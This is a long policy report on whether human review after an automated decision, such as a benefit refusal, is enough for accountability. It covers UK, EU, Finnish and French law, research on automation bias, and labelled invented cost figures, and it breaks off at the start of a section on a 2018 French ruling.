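# Human review after an automated decision: when it is enough, and what it costs

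## When a person can review an automated decision

In human review after an automated decision, an institution lets software decide a case and has a person examine the result only afterwards, usually when someone complains. Typical cases include credit applications, benefit claims and fraud checks that freeze a bank account. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives all three as examples. It is a chapter of the draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published in March 2026. The UK GDPR is the country's general data protection law.

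On the ICO's reading, a decision counts as automated if nobody meaningfully considered the case before the result took effect, even if a programmer wrote the rules and a clerk typed in the claimant's details.

A person can review an automated decision before it takes effect (prior review, which lawyers call *ex ante*) or afterwards (later review, or *ex post*). People disagree about whether later review is enough to keep an institution answerable for what its software does, partly because they use the word "review" for procedures that have little in common.

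### Where a person can step in

A hypothetical benefits office uses software to decide claims. Its staff can act at four points, the first before anyone files a claim.

Officials design the system by choosing its rules, data and thresholds. A change at this stage affects every later claim, but the designer has no particular claimant in view. The ICO does not count design as human involvement in a decision because it happens too early to alter a specific outcome directly. The ICO makes an exception that is slightly awkward to apply. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, and the software only rejects the others, the ICO treats the rejection as a human decision because the software evaluates nothing about the customer. The exception does not cover a lettings platform whose software weighs a person's letting history and payment behaviour. A benefit rule such as "refuse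 anyone with savings above a fixed sum" seems to fall somewhere between these two cases.

A caseworker can also approve each claim before the answer goes out, which is the simplest form of prior review. In the ICO's example from employment, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. For this involvement to be meaningful, the ICO expects the reviewer in every case to have the authority to change the result, have enough training to understand the system's limits, and consider the data behind the output. A caseworker who signs whatever appears on the screen is not meaningfully involved. The tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking is common and is known as automation bias.

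Instead of approving each claim, the caseworker could watch decisions as the software produces them and stop any that look wrong. If the caseworker steps away, a claim awaiting approval stays pending, but a claim that is only being watched can be refused without anyone checking it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, considers real-time oversight the stage that can matter most, since an operator can still intervene before the output takes effect. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also describes a mixed design for welfare claims, in which the system should alert an operator when income records conflict with what the claimant declared and, if necessary, hand the case over. The EDPS warns that without an explicit mechanism for this handover, the software may carry on even after registering high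 uncertainty.

The last opportunity for review comes after the claimant has received the refusal, when a reviewer can reverse the decision but can no longer prevent it.

### Involvement and intervention

*What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another chapter of the ICO's draft, reserves "involvement" for the part people play while an organisation is making a decision, and "intervention" for a review that the affected person obtains afterwards. The ICO warns readers not to confuse the two, presumably because they are close to synonyms in ordinary English.

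If a person was meaningfully involved in a decision, it does not count as automated, and the special rules on automated decisions do not apply. Human intervention is one of the safeguards those rules require when they do apply. A review afterwards, however thorough, therefore cannot turn an automated decision into a human one. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit limits in real time. Those decisions are automated even though a person will look at an individual case if the customer challenges the outcome.

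The ICO expects much the same qualities of the person at both moments. After the decision, the reviewer should again have discretion and authority to change the outcome, and should understand the system's limitations and risks, including bias. The organisation should give the reviewer all the data that the software used, and the reviewer should weigh it with any new evidence from the person affected. The organisation should also record how the review went.

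The ICO does not count spot checks as involvement, because some decisions will go out without a check, or as intervention, because the affected person does not start them. This is a sensible reading of individual rights, but it leaves one of the few methods for finding errors that nobody has complained about outside both categories. The text is a draft and may still change. The ICO says in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) that it will inform a statutory code of practice that has not yet been written.

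### Four kinds of later review

After a refusal has been sent, the case can still reach a human reviewer in several ways, which differ mainly in who starts the review.

The ICO's "intervention" is review on request, which happens only if the affected person asks. British benefit law has a similar process. In *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, the UK government tells claimants that they can ask for a decision to be looked at again. Claimants don't have to ask, but the step is called "mandatory" because they must usually complete it before they can appeal. The office that made the original decision reconsiders it, then sends a notice with its conclusion, its reasons and the evidence. The office can change that one decision or leave it as it was.

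In the strict sense, compulsory reconsideration means that the institution must reopen the case without being asked. The law enforcement part of the *Data Protection Act 2018* contains an example. An authority that takes a significant automated decision about someone must normally inform the person and allow a challenge. If it needs to dispense with these safeguards, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, it may do so on condition that it reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. Such a rule makes sense because people who do not know about a decision cannot ask for a review, so somebody else must have a duty to start one. Like review on request, compulsory reconsideration can change the individual decision, but it also reaches people who would never have asked.

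In a sampled audit, the institution or an outside auditor has people check a sample of finished decisions. The EDPS considers this practical when there are too many cases for a person to review each one, but it acknowledges that the sampled decisions have already taken effect and that people outside the sample may live with unnoticed errors. It therefore wants samples that represent different groups of people, with more frequent checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An audit mainly changes the system, through software corrections or better training for its operators. People in the sample who are owed money get it only if the office reopens their files.

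The remaining route is an appeal to an independent body. As with review on request, the affected person starts it, but the people who judge the case do not work for the office that decided it. For British benefits, this body is the First-tier Tribunal. According to the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a charity that advises on benefits, the tribunal can replace the decision with any decision it thinks right. This is close to fresh review, in which the reviewer decides the case anew without deferring to the first decision. The new decision can therefore be less favourable to the claimant than the old one. The basic time limit for appealing is one month.

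### Accountability, accuracy and liability

Whether any of these procedures makes an institution accountable depends on what accountability is, and the word has grown vague. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), compares it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens, a scholar of public administration, proposes a narrow definition instead. Accountability is a relation between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, an audit office or a parliament. It has three parts:

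- Explanation: the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
- Judgement: the forum can ask questions and pass judgement on that conduct.
- Consequences: the actor may face some result, such as a fine, disciplinary measures or damaging publicity.

The consequences need not follow in a given case, but they must be possible. Otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot impose formal sanctions, are often very effective at securing redress. He also counts a forum's power to block or amend a decision as a consequence, so overturning a refusal qualifies even if nobody at the office is penalized.

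Accountability in this sense concerns what actors have already done, and Bovens places advance orders and directives under the wider heading of control. Approving claims before they take effect is also control, unless the person who approves them has to answer to a forum for doing so. A review can therefore come late and still serve accountability, though its lateness may be a strong objection to it as a way of protecting the claimant. The two purposes are connected because, as Bovens points out, actors who expect a bad verdict will often adjust their policies beforehand, so scrutiny after the fact can influence future decisions.

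An office that publishes its decision rules becomes more transparent, but this definition does not yet count it as accountable, because no particular forum has to examine those rules. Review inside the office may not meet the definition either. Bovens allows that a superior can be a forum, but a colleague who reopens a file without questioning anyone about it hardly qualifies. A tribunal fits the definition much better. The actor being held to account is the office. A forum that cannot tell who produced an outcome can hold the organisation to account as a whole. This suits automated refusals well, since the supplier of the software, the officials who set the thresholds and the clerk who entered the data may each have contributed to the mistake.

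Accountability is separate from accuracy. An office that made many mistakes would still be accountable if it defended each of them before a tribunal and bore the consequences, while an office that never made a mistake but answered to nobody would not be. In everyday speech, people blur the difference because they also use "accountable" to praise officials who behave well. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls that usage accountability as a virtue and separates it from accountability as a mechanism, the institutional relation between actor and forum. A procedure for later review can provide the mechanism, but it does not guarantee the virtue, and still less a low number of errors.

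Liability means a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It is narrower than accountability because it is only one of the consequences an actor may face, and one can occur without the other. For example, an ombudsman can hold an office to account without being able to order it to pay, and an office can settle a compensation claim without explaining how the error happened.

### The invented benefits office in figures

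The invented benefits office can now have some numbers. No real office supplied them; they are round values that keep the arithmetic easy.

The office makes 100,000 automated decisions a year, of which 20,000 are refusals. Of these, 3,000 are wrong because the claimant qualified for the money, and 17,000 are right. The office offers review on request. 20% of the wrongly refused claimants (600 people) ask for it, as do 5% of the rightly refused (850 people). Reviewers correct 70% of the wrong refusals they see, or 420 of the 600. For simplicity, we assume they never overturn a right one.

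| Invented benefits office, one year | Refusals | Requests for review | Refusals overturned | Refusals left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 3,000 | 600 | 420 | 2,580 |
| Right refusals | 17,000 | 850 | 0 | 17,000 |
| All refusals | 20,000 | 1,450 | 420 | 19,580 |

Reviewers examined 180 of the 2,580 remaining wrong refusals and missed the mistake. No person examined the other 2,400, because the claimants did not ask for a review. The figures leave out wrong approvals, which are payments to people who do not qualify.

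If the same invented office had to review every refusal without waiting for a request, its reviewers would read 20,000 files a year instead of 1,450, nearly fourteen times as many. If they still recognised 70% of the wrong refusals, they would correct 2,100 and miss 900. It is doubtful that they could maintain that rate without more staff.

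## The argument that review afterwards can be enough

An office that lets software refuse claims, and has people look only at the refusals that claimants dispute, can still argue that it is accountable for all of them. Set out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. Accountability requires someone whom others can compel to explain a decision and correct it. It does not require a human author of the decision.
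2. The institution can undo the harm done before the review, or make it good.
3. Wrong decisions come to a reviewer's notice.
4. The reviewer can judge the case independently of the machine.
5. Review reaches every automated step that settled the outcome.
6. The institution uses what reviewers learn to correct the system.

If all six hold, a wrongly refused claimant eventually gets the money, someone is held responsible for the mistake, and the next claimant is less likely to suffer it. A failure in one can make the others useless. Even a fully independent reviewer can't help a claimant who never asks for a review, and most of the wrongly refused claimants in the invented benefits office never asked for one.

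The following sections test premises 2 to 6. Premise 1 has to come first because if it is false, the refusal would be objectionable from the moment the software made it, and having a person review it more quickly or carefully would not help.

### Explaining a decision that nobody made

Bovens's definition of accountability supports premise 1 because the actor who explains and faces consequences can be an organisation. The invented office could send an officer who had never seen the claim, and that officer could tell a tribunal which income record and threshold produced the refusal. The tribunal could then replace the decision.

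Such an explanation may be second-hand, but Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that human decisions are not much more transparent than automated ones. We have no direct access to other people's reasoning, and officials can be mistaken or insincere about their own. Courts have elaborate rules for testing human testimony, much as engineers have specialist tools for testing software. Huq adds that an automated decision also has human reasons behind it, which people supplied earlier when they chose the training data and decided what the system should predict.

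This works well for a written benefit rule but less well for a model that has learned its own pattern from old cases, because the designers may be able to justify their choice of data without being able to explain why the model refused a particular claimant. Huq claims only a rough equality between people and machines across ordinary cases, so premise 1 still holds, but this difficulty limits the kind of system an office can use. If nobody can explain a refusal to the tribunal, the office fails the first part of Bovens's test.

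Huq also doubts that any decision is purely automated, because designing and maintaining any system takes so much human work. A right to a human decision would therefore mean little if any human contribution, at any time, satisfied it. He concludes that the right must concern timing, and that it requires human judgement after the software has classified a particular person. He calls this *ex post* involvement, but he uses the term more broadly than this report does, to cover both a caseworker who checks a refusal before it goes out and a tribunal that hears the case months later.

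The phrase "right to a human decision" is ambiguous. *The right to human decision* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to exclude machines from some kinds of decision. The right to contest is compatible with premise 1, because the machine still makes the first decision. The other two conflict with it, at least if their supporters think accountability depends on those rights.

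### Whether dignity requires a human decision

The main reason for wanting a human to make the decision is dignity. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that some legal scholars value human intervention because it acknowledges that a person is never fully defined in advance. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, which proponents of replacing flawed human deciders with machines fail to take into account. German constitutional law offers a precedent of sorts in a ruling Huq cites, where the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not treat people as objects and struck down a power to shoot down hijacked planes. On this view, using software to refuse a claimant because she resembles a statistical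 pattern wrongs her, and correcting the decision later gives her the money but does not undo the wrong.

Huq replies that "dignity" is too vague to settle anything on its own, citing a survey that found five different meanings of the word in US Supreme Court opinions. He also questions whether people feel more respected when a human decides. In a mass system such as welfare, a claimant may find an impersonal decision less humiliating than having her failings aired before a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and may dislike her.

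I find the second reply only partly convincing as an answer to the dignity view, because

 it concerns how claimants feel, whereas the objection concerns what the state owes them. Someone who thinks a machine should never send a person to prison will not change her mind on learning that the prisoner found it less embarrassing.

Huq, however, concedes that machines should be kept away from decisions with an ethical component and from those with no measurable outcome to predict, which narrows the disagreement. If the invented office refuses a claim because the claimant's savings exceed a fixed sum, it is hard to see what a human author would add to her dignity. But premise 1 is much less secure when the office has to judge whether she had a good reason for missing an appointment.

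Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026), a law professor at Oxford, examines the motives for the right, from accuracy to dignity, in a paper also called *The Right to a Human Decision*. He concludes that the right has failed on all of them. He wants the law to protect human agency, with people involved "before, after, and above the loop", rather than leave matters to better software. A "human in the loop" is a person who takes part in the decision process itself. In an interview for Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, he says that a human in the loop may be a good start but often won't work, and asks how the law can create real opportunities to contest automated decisions. Later review would be one of several such opportunities.

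Later review could also satisfy a version of the dignity view on which respecting people means hearing them out and answering them. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern whole systems in advance. A second 2025 paper by Yurrita and colleagues notes that a growing number of researchers want systems to be contestable to protect dignity and autonomy. If a hearing is what matters, premise 1 stands, and the remaining question is when the hearing must take place. US courts have faced that question in benefit cases.

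### Huq's doubts about individual review

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, but he does not support later review either. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story the data scientist Cathy O'Neil tells. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, and she was denied housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq thinks this apparently excellent argument for human review is misleading, because it draws attention to one corrected error and away from the errors that a system of review would add.

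Reviewers may reverse correct decisions as well as wrong ones. Huq's main example is US federal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made formerly binding sentencing guidelines advisory. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. He also cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate when they overrode a risk score.

Huq also does not expect the people with the strongest cases to be the ones who ask for review. Wealth, education and social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and reviewers cannot easily tell an honest claimant from a dishonest one. Where the law fixes in advance which facts count, a claimant's other reasons are irrelevant. If the software ignores a fact that should count, Huq would rather have it consider that fact for everyone than leave each claimant to raise it.

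The sentencing example shows that discretion made judges less consistent, which is not quite the same as less accurate, and those judges were choosing a punishment rather than checking a record for mistakes. The point about fixed rules does little to answer Taylor's case. Her problem was a false record, and a rule with a closed list of relevant facts doesn't protect anyone when one of those facts is wrong. The argument for repairing the system for everyone is stronger, though somebody still has to discover that it needs repair.

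Huq ends by suggesting a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which courts could enforce. At a minimum, the system should not rely on flawed training data and should meet the usual standards of its industry. Huq accepts premise 1 here, since the institution answers for a decision that no person made, but disputes the assumptions that the right cases reach a reviewer and that the reviewer improves them.

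### How affected people judge mixed decision-makers

People's reactions are relevant to Huq's claim that claimants might prefer a machine, though they cannot prove what dignity requires. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rent out property to holidaymakers and then surveyed 223 participants online. The survey described a municipality looking for illegal holiday rentals, a task for which Amsterdam had suggested an algorithmic system. The scenarios varied in whether the software decided alone or together with a person, in the type of model (fixed rules or probabilities) and in the source of the data (public or non-public).

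Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, its benevolence towards them and its integrity, and then rated the fairness of the process. They rated the mixed decision-maker as more able and more benevolent than the software alone. An unplanned, exploratory analysis suggested they also thought it had more integrity. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect of its own.

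Participants seemed to see the process as fairer when a person was involved because they thought the decision-maker was more competent and more principled. Perceived benevolence did not seem to explain the effect. This is some evidence against the idea that people want a human decider mainly for warmth, and it suggests that they might accept an automated decision if they trusted the system's competence.

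The survey used imagined cases and compared full automation with a mixed arrangement, so it cannot show whether people would be equally satisfied with a person who reviewed decisions only afterwards. Yurrita and colleagues also report that two earlier studies, in which a person supervised the algorithm's decisions, found no significant difference in perceived fairness between mixed and fully automated deciders. A third found an advantage for mixed deciders, but it depended on the complexity of the task and whether participants saw the alternatives side by side.

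### Prior review often fails too

Defenders of later review can also argue that it looks worse than review before a decision takes effect only if the earlier reviewers reliably catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that they do. He examined 41 policy documents that prescribe or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

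Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people cannot reliably provide any of the three kinds of oversight. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges depart from risk scores, they often do so to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release. There are exceptions, such as child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who Green says overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

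He also objects that a requirement for human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable and let the agency blame the employee who failed to stop it. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the employee's position the "moral crumple zone", according to Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*. A human author can therefore weaken accountability, because questions are directed at a caseworker who had little control over the result.

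The EDPS describes a related problem, "quasi-automation" (a term it takes from Wagner, 2019), in which a person formally makes the decision but in practice follows the system's recommendation. Its example is Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, which used software to classify suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the software. Where staff rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the process is automated and to oversee it accordingly.

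Sele and Chugunova's experiment in *Putting a Human in the Loop* shows how the opportunity to intervene can fail to help. In autumn 2021, they asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's performance in a maths test from short personal profiles. The students could take advice from a statistical model or from human participants in an earlier study. The researchers chose human estimates that almost matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

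When students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the algorithm 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, the figure rose by 7 percentage points, and they reported more confidence in their predictions. Yet their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. The students were a poor safeguard against large errors, because they were less likely to adjust advice with a large error than advice with a small one, and when they did correct a large error, they tended to change the advice by less.

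The students had no special training and only a short profile to work from, whereas a benefits caseworker with access to payslips can sometimes see what the software got wrong. Sele and Chugunova expect the result to depend on the reviewer's expertise and access to information. Himmelreich (2026) takes a more radical view in *Humans Out of the Loop*. Drawing on research on decision support, he argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore the machine's advice when it would be most useful. He concludes that people who know this about themselves should commit in advance to following the machine's advice.

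None of this evidence shows that later review works better. An automated decision can also influence someone who reviews it afterwards, which psychologists call anchoring. But a later reviewer usually has the claimant's objection as a guide to where the mistake may be. Green is equally critical of review on request, which puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to use it.

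His alternative is institutional oversight, which has two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency must justify in writing why it suits the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public must then be able to examine the justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm without democratic approval. In the invented office, this would mean testing whether caseworkers can spot wrong refusals before relying on them to do so. The tests would not help a claimant who was wrongly refused anyway, so the office would still need some form of later review.

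### What only prior review can do

The EDPS is as sceptical as Green about careless oversight. It lists the belief that people and machines work better together as a flawed assumption, and warns that a badly designed combination may have the weaknesses of both. But it still thinks real-time oversight can matter most, because it can prevent harm. Even a good reviewer who comes in later cannot stop a refusal from leaving a tenant without rent money that month.

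Prior review gives operators an opportunity to prevent harm, but the EDPS says they also need enough time to react, an interface that helps them intervene, and real authority to override the system. Even with that authority, they may hesitate for fear that the system will turn out to have been right. If an office cannot meet these conditions, its caseworkers will seldom use the opportunity.

The EDPS's position does not refute premise 1, because preventing harm and answering for it are different tasks. An office could accept that position and still hold that accountability does not require a human to have made the decision. But the poor record of prior review does not justify abandoning it where an office could do it properly. How well the office would have to do it depends partly on what each kind of review costs.

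### What a correction costs

Suppose, again using invented figures, that the benefits office has caseworkers read all 20,000 refusals before they go out, at half an hour each. That takes 10,000 hours a year. Under review on request, reviewers spend three hours on each of the 1,450 cases, because they also have to consider the claimant's arguments and new evidence. They correct 420 wrong refusals in 4,350 hours, or about 10.4 hours per correction.

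Prior reading costs more in total, but its cost per correction depends on how many of the 3,000 wrong refusals the readers catch.

| Share of wrong refusals caught by prior reading (invented office) | Refusals corrected | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 16.7 |
| 32% | 960 | 10.4 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 2,100 | 4.8 |

Once readers catch about 32% of the errors, prior reading costs less per correction than review on request. It would then also correct more than twice as many refusals, before anyone went without money. None of the studies above measured a catch rate for benefit refusals, so there is no good basis for assuming that real caseworkers' rate would be above or below 32%.

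Review on request can compete only because claimants are more likely to dispute wrong refusals than correct ones. In the invented office, wrong refusals make up 15% of all refusals but 41% of disputed ones. The 10.4 hours do not include the time claimants spend on their requests, a real burden that does not appear in the office's budget.

The break-even point is sensitive to the time per review. If reviewers needed only one hour per request, each correction would take about 3.5 hours, and people reading cases before the decision would have to catch almost 97% of the errors to match that.

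The comparison also assumes that nobody overturns a correct refusal. Huq's warning about new errors matters more for prior reading because the readers see many more correct decisions. If they caught 32% of the wrong refusals but reversed 5% of the 17,000 correct ones, they would correct 960 errors and create 850 new ones. Reviewers who reversed 5% of the 850 correct refusals that claimants disputed would create about 43 new errors.

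The office could also have caseworkers review only the refusals that its software flags as doubtful. If the software flagged 5,000 refusals that included 2,000 of the wrong ones, and caseworkers caught 32% of those errors, they would correct 640 refusals in 2,500 hours, or about 3.9 hours each. This would take less time per correction than reading everything or waiting for complaints, but it depends on the software being able to identify which of its own decisions are doubtful.

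## Laws that rely on human review after the decision

An office comparing the cost of review before and after a decision may find that the law already settles part of the choice. Several laws let institutions automate decisions if the people affected can have a person review the case afterwards. These laws differ on whether that condition is enough by itself.

### The GDPR's ban and its exceptions

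Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treated this right as a prohibition in its 2023 judgment on the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, even though the wording suggests that people have to invoke it. An institution therefore needs an exception before it can automate such a decision.

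Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has given explicit consent, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention from the controller (the organisation responsible for the data), express a point of view and contest the decision. This minimum does not apply when a law authorises the decision. That law must contain its own "suitable measures", which include human intervention according to the GDPR's non-binding preamble.

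The invented benefits office would probably need the third exception, with a statute that gives it the power to refuse claims automatically. People who depend on the money can hardly give free consent, and a benefit is not a contract. The statute would also set most of the details of the review.

Under Article 22, later review is therefore necessary but not sufficient. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that had received the drivers' complaint in 2020, reports the Dutch authority's finding that no person took part when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. Uber intends to appeal. A spokesperson quoted in Toby Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch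 regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, says that the company's policies include human reviews and opportunities to dispute decisions. If Uber used people as it describes, the authority may have the facts wrong. But a dispute procedure is one of the safeguards that must accompany an exception, and cannot replace the exception itself.

The European Commission wants to loosen Article 22. On 19 November 2025 it proposed amending several digital laws at once, as described in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal would replace the right in Article 22 with a list of cases in which organisations may automate decisions. It would also let them rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision, which would make that exception much easier to use.

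The member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text in the Council appeared to drop them. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Digital Rulebook* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, lists no change to Article 22 in its summary of the GDPR amendments. This is consistent with the earlier report but doesn't quite confirm it. Negotiations start only when the European Parliament has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article stays in force until the two sides reach a deal.

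### The UK's right of challenge

The UK has already dropped the general ban. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The solicitor Emma Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

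Article 22A contains the test of meaningful human involvement on which the ICO's guidance rests. Anyone who applies it must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate a person's characteristics or predict their behaviour. If nobody was meaningfully involved and the decision is significant for the person affected, Article 22C requires four safeguards. The organisation must:

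- give the person information about the decision;
- enable them to make representations, or in plainer words to give their side;
- enable them to obtain human intervention from the organisation;
- enable them to contest the decision.

The last three safeguards overlap, and the ICO accepts that people may use all of them at once by challenging a decision. The organisation must respond within a month, or within three months if the request is complex or the person has made several. A challenge is unlikely to succeed without the first safeguard, so the ICO expects the organisation to explain the particular outcome. A refused borrower might need to know which data the lender used, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified.

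An organisation that automates decisions with ordinary personal data no longer has to show consent, a contract or an authorising statute. It still needs a lawful basis for using the data, but Article 22B rules out a new one called recognised legitimate interests. The government's summary, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025: data protection and privacy changes*, gives crime prevention and emergencies as examples. Apart from this exclusion, the UK comes closest to accepting that later review is enough, provided people know about the decision and can ask for a review.

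The rule for sensitive data is stricter. Article 22B forbids fully automating a significant decision that rests even partly on special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity, unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the decision uses only data that the person has explicitly agreed to. The second is that the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and that the processing is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest. A benefits office that automates disability claims would have to meet the second condition, because it cannot assess those claims without medical evidence. The rule would not apply to an office that looked only at savings and income.

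Article 22D lets the Secretary of State specify by regulations which kinds of human participation count as meaningful, subject to a vote in Parliament. A broad definition of meaningful participation would take many decisions outside the rules. The Secretary of State can also add to the safeguards, but cannot use these regulations to amend Article 22C itself.

Organisations are still waiting for the regulator's final guidance. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* says that the regulator had indicated a final version for the summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. By then the office had formally become the Information Commission. Mondaq does not expect the statutory AI code before 2027.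 The code will carry more weight than the guidance, because courts will have to take it into account in relevant cases.

### Reconsideration without notice

The UK's rules for police and other law enforcement bodies start with the same four safeguards but cover only decisions with an adverse effect. Section 50C of the Data Protection Act 2018, which the 2025 Act added, lets an authority set aside all four to avoid obstructing an official inquiry, to avoid prejudicing the prevention or prosecution of crime, or to protect public security, national security, or other people's rights and freedoms.

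In exchange, the authority must carry out the reconsideration described in the first section. The suspect may never learn of the decision or the reconsideration, so the reviewer hears nothing from her, even if she could have said that the software had confused her with somebody else. The authority also reviews its own work, which may not amount to accountability in Bovens's sense.

When the authority decides whether a person was meaningfully involved in the reconsideration, the Act requires it to consider how far the second conclusion also came from profiling. An officer who reran the software and copied the answer would be unlikely to satisfy the test.

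Under the looser rule for the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it. Read literally, this would take a decision outside the special protections if an analyst could have stopped it, even if the analyst never opened the file.

### Finland limits what software may decide

Finland has used the statutory exception in Article 22 to let public bodies automate decisions. Its rules start at an earlier stage than the UK's, by addressing which cases are suitable for software to decide. They are in a chapter added to the Administrative Procedure Act in 2023, and Finlex's *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023) has the official text.

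Section 53e allows an authority to decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow rules that people drew up in advance from the applicable law. The section also forbids authorities to decide requests for review automatically. According to official slides on the government's project site, Hankeikkuna (2023), a human should normally examine a review request because it protects legal rights and often calls for judgement that software cannot supply. The case-by-case test also excludes machine-learning systems in practice, according to the same slides.

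The KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), a Finnish employment agency's decision to automate certain statements about jobseekers, summarises the government's reasoning behind the test. A matter qualifies for automation if the answer follows clearly from the law and the facts. It can also qualify even when the legislation leaves plenty of room for interpretation, as long as the authority has a settled practice of deciding such cases in the same way. Checking a claimant's savings against a limit is an obvious candidate, but deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment is not, unless an official has already answered that question.

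Section 53f adds the later review. An authority may decide an individual's case automatically only if the person can challenge every part of the decision, free of charge, before the same authority or another that belongs to the same data controller. Decisions that grant the person's claim without affecting another party are exempt. The person has no need to challenge these decisions, and exempting them saves the authority a great deal of procedure.

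The route to review can be less direct than the section suggests. The KEHA Centre's statements help determine whether a jobseeker receives unemployment benefit, but she cannot appeal against a statement itself. She can ask the employment authority to reconsider it, or appeal against the later decision of the body that pays the benefit. The notice must at least state that software decided the matter and where she can read the authority's decision to introduce the system. Other administrative decisions must also name an official who can answer questions, but section 53g exempts this notice from that requirement.

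Finnish Customs generally automates approvals and leaves refusals to officials. In *Automated decision-making at Finnish Customs*, the agency says that it made about 3.76 million decisions in 2022 and automated 96% of them. Nearly all the automated decisions accept what the customer declared. If Customs does not accept a declaration, an official hears the customer and decides. The software can refuse in a few small exceptions, such as requests to cancel an import declaration.

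Since January 2024, Customs has also been able to grant a request for review automatically if the customer presents a new claim or new evidence. An official must still issue any refusal. The Tax Administration has a similar power under a provision published in Finlex, the state's legal database. It can also refuse requests automatically, but only requests for more time to file a return or other information. These rules depart from the ban in section 53e, but in most cases only to the applicant's advantage. The software could pay out wrongly, and Customs sends some cases to officials at random as a check.

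An agency that refuses a large share of applications should not take encouragement from the 96% figure. If the invented benefits office followed the practice of Finnish Customs, it could automate the 80,000 decisions that grant claims, but officials would have to decide the 20,000 refusals. The office would then bear the cost of prior review for every refusal. Section 53f is less strict and would let the office refuse claims automatically as long as a free review was available and the case needed no individual judgement.

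### What France requires of the algorithm

The French Constitutional Council reached a similar compromise in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018. Parliament had allowed administrative authorities to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone in more cases, and opponents argued that officials would give up their power to software that made its own rules. The Council upheld the change because the law attached conditions.

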